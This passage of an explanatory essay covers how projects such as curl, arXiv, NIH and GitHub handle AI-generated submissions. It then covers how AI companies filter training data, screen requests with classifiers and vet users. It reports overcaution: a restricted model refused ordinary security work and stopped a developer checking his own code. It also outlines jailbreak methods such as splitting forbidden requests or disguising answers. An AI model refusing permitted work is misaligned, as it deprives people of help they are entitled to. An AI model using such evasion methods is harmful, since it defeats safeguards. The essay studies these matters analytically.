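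The timing was also lucky. On 15 September a researcher at Anthropic reported a flaw that could let a malicious server run its own code on a victim's computer. It was the first flaw curl had rated high severity since 2023. The team confirmed it within hours and brought the next release forward by two weeks. The flaw would have been very difficult to exploit, but a report sent in early July might have waited a month. A short closure is a reasonable risk while serious flaws are rare, but the risk grows as AI tools get better at finding them.

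The computer scientist Donald Knuth also temporarily stopped accepting error reports for his books because readers using AI could produce them faster than he could check them, according to a November 2026 column in Newsroom America.

#### Sharing the work

Since 26 October, curl has asked people to report flaws of low or medium severity publicly on GitHub, keeping only more serious ones private. More than 90% of recent submissions could quickly be judged below high severity. Outsiders can now help assess these reports and write fixes. But attackers can also read about a flaw before curl has released the fix, which Stenberg acknowledges is worse for users.

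The first large test came in November, when Anthropic's free scanning service for open-source projects sent curl 45 supposed vulnerabilities at once.

| The team's verdict | Findings |
|---|---|
| Vulnerability | 5 |
| Ordinary bug | 36 |
| Not a bug | 3 |
| Completely wrong | 1 |

The wrong finding recommended a change that would have introduced the vulnerability it warned about. Still, 41 of the 45 pointed to something that needed fixing, a far better record than in 2025. But most of these problems were trivial, and many were unlikely to affect anyone in practice. Stenberg wrote that curl might reconsider taking part if this continued. In early December the scanner sent another 25 findings, all of low severity, and the team put them aside until after its next release.

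curl has also raised its own threshold, and now treats more far-fetched flaws as ordinary bugs. This saves it from writing a formal security notice for each, which every organisation that uses curl might then have to act on.

### Three rules for limiting submissions

arXiv, NIH and GitHub all left careful submitters some way in, but they restricted different things.

| Organisation | Start | Restriction |
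|---|---|---|
| NIH | 25 September 2025 | Six grant applications per researcher per year |
| arXiv | 31 October 2025 | Computer science reviews and position papers need prior peer review |
| GitHub | February 2026 | Projects can limit or switch off outside code contributions |

Good before-and-after figures are hard to find for any of them, so the comparison has to rest mainly on how the rules work.

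#### arXiv's review papers

arXiv publishes scientific papers before peer review, after volunteer moderators have checked that they are suitable. In October 2025 it announced that its computer science section was receiving hundreds of review articles a month, and that AI had made papers without new research results especially quick to write. Authors of review articles and position papers, which argue for an opinion, must now show that a journal or conference has accepted the paper after peer review. Acceptance at a workshop is generally not enough. arXiv had never formally promised to take either kind of paper, and had left them to moderators' discretion.

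Ordinary research papers are unaffected, so this is a partial removal aimed at the part of the archive where AI-written filler is easiest to produce. It divides papers by type, much as the Integrity Institute's method divides attachments. The work of judging the affected papers moves to reviewers at journals and conferences, who also face floods of submissions.

The rule is hardest on early-career researchers who write useful surveys. A well-known professor can post a review on a personal website and expect people to read it, but a student may have to wait months for a journal's decision. By then, a survey of a fast-moving subject could be out of date. Since January 2026, arXiv has also required more than an institutional email address from new authors. Those who haven't already co-authored a paper there need an endorsement from someone established in the field, which is harder to get without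 good connections.

#### NIH's six applications

NIH, the main American funder of medical research, announced its cap in July 2025 after seeing some researchers submit more than 40 applications in a single round. The cap covers new applications, renewals, resubmissions and revisions, with exceptions such as training grants. A researcher who submitted 40 in one round must now submit at least 85% fewer.

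According to NIH, few researchers had submitted more than six applications a year, so the cap doesn't affect most of them. It is also easy to enforce, because NIH only has to count each researcher's applications.

This rule hurts researchers who depend on grants for their salaries and have to apply often. If each application had an independent 15% chance of success (an invented figure), someone who sent ten a year would have an 80% chance of winning at least one grant, compared with 62% for someone who sent six. Newcomers who lead only one or two applications are better off under this rule than under arXiv's, and may face less competition. But a joint application counts toward the limit of every researcher who leads it, so a senior scientist may hesitate to use one of six applications on a project with a junior colleague.

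#### GitHub's switch

Outsiders usually offer code to an open-source project through a "pull request", which a maintainer has to review before accepting. Since February 2026 GitHub has let projects accept pull requests only from approved collaborators, or turn them off. Either setting immediately protects a small team from AI-written code without anyone having to judge individual contributions, but it also closes the usual route by which a stranger becomes a collaborator.

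curl's experience suggests how large that loss can be. It also received a wave of AI-assisted pull requests in autumn 2026, some of them poor, from people who did not seem to understand their own changes. Instead of shutting outsiders out, it limited each contributor to two open pull requests at a time, whether or not they used AI. By 21 November it had merged code from more than 200 people that year, a record, according to Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] November 21, 2026*. Five newcomers had each had at least ten changes accepted, something only 14 people in total had managed in 2026.

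Many of these newcomers had help from AI, and Stenberg credits the public list of security reports with giving them things to fix. Limiting contributions to collaborators would have kept out nearly all of them. The cap of two mainly slows people who send many changes before anyone has checked the first, though it may frustrate a skilled newcomer with a lot of time. Another drawback is that Stenberg now spends more of his week reviewing other people's code. For a project with one unpaid maintainer, GitHub's switch may be the only realistic choice.

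### Can software pick out AI-written text?

NIH's policy also says the agency won't consider applications that AI has substantially written, and that it may investigate or end a grant if it discovers this later. This rule is much harder to enforce than the cap because NIH has to detect the AI writing.

The best detectors are now much more accurate than the OpenAI classifier that caught 26% of AI-written text. In *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, Jabarian and Imas (2025) tested three commercial detectors and an open-source one on nearly 2,000 human-written passages, from news articles to CVs, and on AI-written counterparts. The best commercial product, Pangram, almost never mistook human writing for AI writing or the reverse, even on short passages and on text that other software had disguised. The open-source detector did far worse.

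Detectors can also be biased against people writing in a second language. *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers* (Liang and colleagues, 2023) tested seven detectors on 91 English-test essays by non-native speakers. On average, the detectors wrongly flagged 61% of them, but they classified essays by American schoolchildren almost perfectly. Many detectors at the time treated predictable wording as a sign of AI, and people with a smaller vocabulary tend to write more predictably. When the researchers had ChatGPT enrich the vocabulary of the non-native speakers' essays, the share flagged as AI-written fell to about 12%, which means these writers could lower their risk of being flagged by using AI.

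Detectors can avoid this bias. Jiang and colleagues (2024), who work for the testing company ETS, trained detectors on essays from a graduate admissions test. The detectors were almost perfectly accurate and showed no bias against non-native speakers. But they were trained and tested on the same kind of essay, so a funder or journal that buys a general product can't assume it will do as well on its own submissions. Even a detector that wrongly flagged only 0.5% of human-written applications would flag 50 in every 10,000, and each of those applicants could lose a grant.

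AI-written text is a poor sign that a submission is worthless. A researcher may have a good idea and use AI to express it in clear English, which is especially useful to someone writing in a second language. At curl, a perfect detector would have flagged every recent report, because all of them involved AI. Roughly 15% of the year's reports described a vulnerability and another 43% an ordinary bug, so a filter that rejected AI-written text would have discarded real problems in nearly three of every five reports.

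Stenberg asks reporters for evidence instead. He wants a short opening paragraph in their own words and a "reproducer", a small program that triggers the flaw when the team runs it. A chatbot can write the paragraph too, but the team can check whether the reproducer works. Writing one used to be among the hardest parts of a report, and Stenberg says it now takes only a prompt or two. An honest newcomer can therefore meet this requirement more easily now, without a reputation, an endorsement or perfect English. Grant applications have no equivalent, because funders must decide before anyone can test whether the proposed research works.

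## AI models: removing dangerous knowledge or monitoring its use

When someone asks a chatbot about a virus or a flaw in a web server, the AI company also has to answer or refuse before it knows what the person will do next. It can train the model without the dangerous knowledge, screen questions and answers for misuse, or give the full capability only to people it has checked. Refusing everyone works fairly well for the most dangerous biology, which few honest users need, but badly for computer security, where defenders need much the same help as attackers. Anyone who is refused can also turn to a downloadable model, and the best of these are only months behind the leading chatbots.

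### Training a model without the dangerous material

A language model learns by predicting the next piece of text in an enormous collection of documents, and it stores what it learns in numbers called weights. Developers usually then train the model to refuse dangerous requests, but the dangerous knowledge remains in the weights. Some companies publish their models' weights, and anyone who downloads them can remove the safeguards with further training. A few hundred training steps can make the knowledge accessible again.

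O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tested whether a model would be safer if it had never read the material. They did not work with real weapons instructions. Instead they used a public set of questions on related but fairly harmless subjects, such as how scientists modify viruses. Their filter had three steps:

1. An existing AI model read 24,453 documents on these subjects and listed their key terms.
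2. Software searched every training document for the terms. About 92% of documents passed this check and went straight into the training data.
3. A small classifier, trained partly on examples labelled by experts, read the rest and rejected those it judged to be about the dangerous subjects.

The filter used less than 1% of the computing power that training required. For most of the training, however, the team skipped the third step and discarded every document that failed the keyword search, about 8% of the total. This also removed many harmless biology documents, but the team preferred that to leaving dangerous ones in.

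The team then trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters (weights), which was small even in 2025. When the filtered models had to rate each possible answer to a dangerous question separately, they did no better than chance. On ordinary multiple-choice questions, the filter reduced scores less than the best method of suppressing knowledge after training. The filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one on tests of general knowledge, common sense and reading.

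The filter's main advantage was that the removed knowledge was hard to put back. When the team trained the filtered models on up to 305 million tokens (short pieces of text) about the missing subjects, the models resisted relearning them more than ten times as long as models with safeguards added after training. Further training on unrelated text, which many companies do for ordinary reasons, quickly undid the added safeguards but restored none of the filtered knowledge.

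#### A model can still read

A filtered model can still use dangerous information if someone supplies it. The team wrote 1,000 questions that a non-expert could answer easily with the summary of a scientific paper, but not without it. The filtered models did well when given the summary. Adding a method that suppresses knowledge after training helped, but no combination of defences stopped an attacker who both retrained the model and supplied the text.

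O'Brien and colleagues point out that people who can find the right paper may not need the model much. That is true of a single fact, but it is less reassuring for a long project, where a beginner may need help understanding and combining a dozen papers.

Filtering also works better on knowledge than on behaviour. For example, it has not reliably stopped models from producing abuse, which requires no special facts. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* judges filtering more effective for broad subjects than for narrow behaviours, and lists cost, filtering errors and damage to training data quality as obstacles.

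### Putting the knowledge back for $100

*The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) estimates that anyone with suitable text could reverse the *Deep Ignorance* filter for less than $100 by training on 305 million tokens. O'Brien and colleagues had expected the main obstacle to be getting the text. The documents and questions they used had cost more than $200,000 to produce, and truly dangerous material should be harder to collect.

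Maiwald and colleagues tested a case where the removed data was easy to get. They trained models that predict proteins instead of words, and left viral proteins out of the training data. This made the models worse at predicting viral proteins, especially the larger models, and hardly affected their predictions for other proteins. But most protein sequences are public, and training on the missing ones restored nearly all the lost ability for under $80, even in the largest model. The researchers conclude that developers may also need to control access to the models or to the data.

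A filter is most useful when the material it removes is hard to find elsewhere. That may be true of unpublished laboratory methods, but not of the many attack techniques that computer security researchers publish so others can defend against them.

#### Stronger filters

Newer methods remove more of the target knowledge and less of everything else. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual tokens from the training data instead of whole documents, so a model could still learn from the harmless parts of a page. They used medicine as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge because their models were too small to be dangerous. Their largest model (1.8 billion parameters) predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing power, compared with about one-thirtieth for whole-document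 filtering. Removing tokens also preserved more of the model's knowledge of biology for the same reduction in medical knowledge.

In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) filtered medical documents out of a model's training data. After every 50 steps of ordinary training, they also took one step that made the model worse at predicting text from some of the removed documents. They found that, with filtering alone, an attacker would need to train a model of about a billion parameters on 100,000 tokens of medical text to bring it up to the level of an unfiltered one. With their method, the attacker would need 2.09 million.

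That is a 20-fold improvement, but both amounts are small. A token is roughly three-quarters of a word, so the attacker needs about 20 books instead of one. Filtering alone also failed much sooner here than in *Deep Ignorance*. The results are not directly comparable, because Glarou and Jaggi measured how well a smaller model predicted medical text, while O'Brien and colleagues measured whether their model could answer difficult questions.

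#### Knowledge that a company can switch off

All these filters take knowledge away from vaccine researchers as well as would-be attackers. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) tries to avoid this by storing sensitive subjects in separate parts of the model. The model has a large core for general knowledge and small modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a rare programming language. During training, text about viruses always updates the virology module but only sometimes updates the core. With that module switched off, the model performs much like one trained without virology.

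A company could then switch the module on for a vaccine laboratory and off for everyone else, or delete it before publishing the weights. One training run replaces the five that separately filtered models would need. The method also works better than ordinary filtering when labels are incomplete. When the team labelled only half the training data, an ordinary filter let through so much that the model predicted the forbidden subjects as well as a normal model does after 85% of its training. With modules, the figure was 60%, so the model still kept a lot of the knowledge.

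The researchers tested models with up to 5 billion parameters and measured how well they predicted text, not what they could help someone do. They also acknowledge that it may be impossible to cleanly separate useful knowledge from dangerous knowledge when the two overlap. This is a serious problem in computer security, since a programmer who understands how to prevent a flaw usually knows roughly how to exploit it.

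O'Brien and colleagues suggest a simpler arrangement for companies that keep their weights private. A company could leave dangerous knowledge out of the model and let trusted users connect it to a database of the missing material. The filtered model's ability to use information it is given would then be an advantage.

### Screening questions and answers

The alternative to removing knowledge is to monitor how people use it. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes a system that Anthropic built to stop people from getting help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Its main target was "universal jailbreaks", ways of asking that get past a model's safeguards on almost any question in a field. A beginner would need many detailed answers to build a weapon, so a jailbreak that yields only one matters much less.

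Anthropic starts with a written list of permitted and forbidden subjects, which it calls a constitution. For example, explaining school chemistry is permitted, while helping someone obtain restricted chemicals is not. An AI model then writes many examples of both kinds, and Anthropic uses them to train two classifiers. One checks the user's question, and the other checks the answer as the model writes it and can stop it partway through.

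Anthropic invited 405 people to attack an early version of its Constitutional Classifiers and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. In more than 3,000 hours, nobody got detailed answers to all ten forbidden questions, but that version refused far too many harmless requests. According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, a more practical version then cut the success rate of attacks from 86% to 4.4%. That version refused an additional 0.38% of ordinary requests and increased the computation needed to run the model by 23.7%. A later public challenge produced one universal jailbreak.

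Further testing showed that attackers could split a forbidden request into parts that looked harmless, or have the model disguise its answer so that it made sense only when read with the question. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, therefore built a classifier that reads the question and answer together. This took more computing power, so they put a less demanding check in front of it. In the final version, that check uses signals from inside the model and sends only about 5.5% of conversations to the full classifier.

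| System | Serious weaknesses found | Ordinary traffic refused | Computing cost (earlier design = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier design, separate classifiers | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% | 100 |
| One classifier for question and answer | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Cheap check, then full classifier | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% | 28 |
| Final version, with internal signals | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

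The earlier design refused less here than the 0.38% reported in 2025, probably because the team had adjusted it to intervene less often. The final version adds about 1% to the cost of running a model.

The fall in cost is well established, but the gain in protection is less certain. Testers found one serious weakness in 198,000 attempts, compared with the three to four expected at the earlier design's rate. If each attempt had the same independent chance of success, a result this low would happen by luck about 12% of the time even if the new system were no better. Experts working outside the reward programme also found universal jailbreaks for the third system in the table, though they needed a lot of effort and automated tools.

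#### When nearly every refusal is a mistake

People who seek help with biological weapons are presumably very rare, so most refusals must be mistakes. Suppose a service receives 100 million requests a month and 1,000 of them are serious attempts to get such help. A system that refuses 0.05% of requests would refuse 50,000. Even if it caught all 1,000 attempts, only 2% of its refusals would be correct.

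The system can still be worth having. If each mistaken refusal cost the user $20, an invented and fairly generous figure, honest users would lose about $1 million a month. Leaving aside computing costs, the system would justify that loss if it reduced the monthly chance of a $10 billion attack by one in 10,000. If it were used against fraud that costs each victim $1,000, it would have to prevent about 1,000 cases a month.

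### What a request leaves out

In *AI safety is not a model property*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor doubt that this kind of screening can work for most misuse, because a model that lacks the context of a request will both block honest work and let misuse through. Better training cannot fix this. A phishing email, for example, is malicious because of the document or web page it links to, which the model writing the email is never given. Like Anderljung and Hazell, they would therefore put most defences downstream, for example in email scanners.

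This argument is strong when someone downstream can stop the attack or repair the damage. A bank can refund a stolen payment, and a company can restore its files from a backup. But nobody can recall a contagious virus once it has started to spread. Biology has downstream defences too, such as checks by companies that make DNA to order, but a single failure could kill so many people that an earlier barrier is also worth having, even if it makes many mistakes.

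Context also matters less for the worst biological requests. Hardly anyone has a good reason to ask a public chatbot how to produce a weapon, so a company can refuse everyone without working out who is asking or why. Anthropic's classifiers do roughly this. They are a form of detection, but they detect forbidden subjects rather than bad intentions. For honest users, the effect is close to removing some of the model's knowledge of a small part of biology and chemistry.

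### When defenders need the same answers

In computer security, defenders and attackers need much of the same knowledge. A company protecting its website has to look for the same flaws an intruder would, and may need to show that an attack works before anyone agrees to fix the flaw.

Anthropic ran into this problem in June 2026, when it released Fable 5, a restricted public version of Mythos, a model with strong hacking abilities. Security researchers complained that Fable refused almost anything related to their work, according to ifeng Tech's *Cybersecurity researchers question whether Anthropic Fable's guardrails are too strict* (2026), a Chinese news report. One researcher said it would not even help her read a blog post. After a refusal, a weaker model took over the conversation. Matt Suiche, a security specialist, thought the system reacted to keywords, so asking for secure code could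 trigger it. He still thought it was better to start too strict and relax the rules later.

Within a week, the US government had decided that the safeguards were too weak. Because of a jailbreak, it effectively barred everyone except US nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5 (Poireault, 2026, *Cyber Experts Urge US to Lift Ban on Anthropic's Frontier AI Models*). The same model was therefore refusing legitimate security work while remaining open to misuse, as Narayanan and Kapoor's argument predicts.

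About 100 security leaders asked the government to reverse the ban, arguing that it deprived defenders of Fable 5 while GLM-5.2, a Chinese model that anyone can download, took its place (Stan, 2026, *100 cyber experts say Fable 5 ban hurts defenders*). Nationality is also a poor way to separate attackers from defenders, since every large country has many of both.

Both models were available again by 1 July. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reported that Anthropic had added a classifier that blocked the jailbreak behind the ban "in over 99% of cases". That figure is the classifier's recall against one known technique, so it is weak evidence of how well the classifier would block a new one.

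Honest users were still running into the safeguards in November. KIberblick's *Claudes Cyber-Schutz bremst Security-Arbeit* (2026) describes a software developer who asked Claude to look for simple security flaws in his own project. Claude found one that he could fix by changing a single line, and then the safeguards stopped the work. Anthropic's rules allow people to test their own systems, but the safeguards could not confirm that the project was his. He finished the job with GLM 5.3, another downloadable model. This is one person's experience, but it shows that a refusal may achieve little when a substitute is easy to find.

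### Fuller access for people the company has checked

A company can get some of the missing context by finding out who its users are. When Anthropic introduced Mythos in April 2026, it gave access only to a small number of organisations that would use it to protect important software. By June it had extended access to hundreds of organisations in 15 countries. Anthropic also has a Cyber Verification Program, which lets approved security professionals use Claude with fewer restrictions. OpenAI has a similar program called Trusted Access for Cyber.

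Anthropic seems to have made its scheme more detailed since then. According to the commentary *Anthropic is drawing a brighter line around "legit" cyber use* (claudenews, 2026), the scheme now has separate levels for defenders, for testers who attack systems with the owner's permission, and for specialised work. Most organisations have to let Anthropic keep records of what they do, so that it can look for misuse. The commentary also cites a figure of 129,000 confirmed vulnerabilities found by Anthropic's partners, but rightly warns that confirmed vulnerabilities may not have been fixed.

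Vetting can greatly reduce the share of attackers among users. To use invented figures, if 1% of the people who want the full capability are attackers, and a scheme accepts 80% of honest applicants and 2% of attackers, then attackers make up only about 0.025% of approved users, or one in 4,000. Monitoring can catch some of the remaining attackers, including criminals who steal an approved user's account.

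The scheme excludes the 20% of honest applicants it turns away and everyone who never applies. A large security company can easily prove what it does, but a volunteer who maintains a small program may have no employer to vouch for them. A developer with an hour's work to do is unlikely to fill in a form and wait. Much of the world's software depends on such people. Vetting should exclude fewer honest users in biology, where most people who need dangerous material work for a laboratory or university that can confirm it.

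### Keeping cryptographic weaknesses secret

In December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI restricted information about attacking cryptography, rather than a model's general abilities. In a joint statement with OpenAI, Anthropic (2026) disclosed that, while testing unreleased models, researchers at both companies had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies told the US government about the findings, limited access to them and tightened security around their most capable models. They are not publishing their methods or exactly when they made the discoveries. They are also adding safeguards to stop their models from helping to develop new attacks on widely used cryptography.

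Secrecy makes more sense here than usual because an attacker has to know how the method works, while a bank only has to know that it should move to the newer "post-quantum" standards. Those standards rest on different mathematics and do not share the weaknesses. The companies could therefore warn defenders to switch while keeping the method secret. This is much harder with an ordinary software flaw, because whoever writes the fix has to understand the flaw, and attackers can often work it out from the fix.

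Some honest users are worse off, because cryptographers cannot check the results or build on them, and organisations have to rely on the companies' claims about how urgent the change is. The companies say there is no immediate threat to the public, but they have brought forward the move of their own systems, which had been several years away, to the first half of 2027.

The secret may not last long, because the two companies made their discoveries separately, which suggests that another well-equipped group could do the same. They acknowledge that American laboratories are not the only ones doing this research, and they cite the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's argument that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. Restricting the findings can only delay their spread, but organisations need that time to replace their cryptography. Once they have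 done so, a method for breaking the old kind will be much less useful, though it may still help an attacker who copied encrypted data earlier and kept it.

### How far behind are downloadable models?

Screening and vetting work only while a company controls the model. Someone who downloads the weights can remove the screening software and needs no one's approval. O'Brien and colleagues wrote in 2025 that downloadable models tended to trail the strongest private ones by six to twelve months. In October 2026, Maiwald and colleagues put the lag at a few months. Neither team measured the lag specifically for biological or computer attacks, and it can vary by subject.

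Downloadable models are already good enough for everyday security work. Hugging Face turned to one when commercial models refused to help it investigate a break-in, and the developer in November turned to one to check his project. Attackers can do the same, so many of those blocked from commercial models would probably switch to downloadable ones for common kinds of hacking. The strongest private models may still find flaws that downloadable ones miss, and restricting those abilities prevents more abuse than restricting common ones.

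Displacement (d in the decision rule) depends on the length of the period considered. Suppose a restriction stops all misuse of a new ability until downloadable models catch up, and every attacker then switches to them. If catching up takes six months, the restriction prevents a quarter of the harm over two years, so displacement is 75%. If it takes three months, displacement is 87.5%. But honest users can also switch once downloadable models catch up, so they lose little after that.

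The value of the restriction therefore depends mostly on what defenders do with the delay. If approved users have the stronger model for six months before attackers get anything similar, they can find and fix many flaws first. This head start gives vetted access a clear advantage over withholding the model from everyone, as OpenAI did with its voice generator. A few months help less in biology, because developing and distributing a vaccine usually takes longer than fixing software.

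Filtering is the only one of these measures that stays with a model after someone downloads it, so it is most useful for models whose weights a company intends to publish. A determined person with the right data can undo it cheaply, but many people who might misuse a model have neither the data nor the skill. Filtering protects less if other developers don't do it, because an attacker can choose an unfiltered model. A developer also has to filter before publishing. If it discovers a dangerous ability later, it can release a safer version, but it cannot take back the copies people already have.
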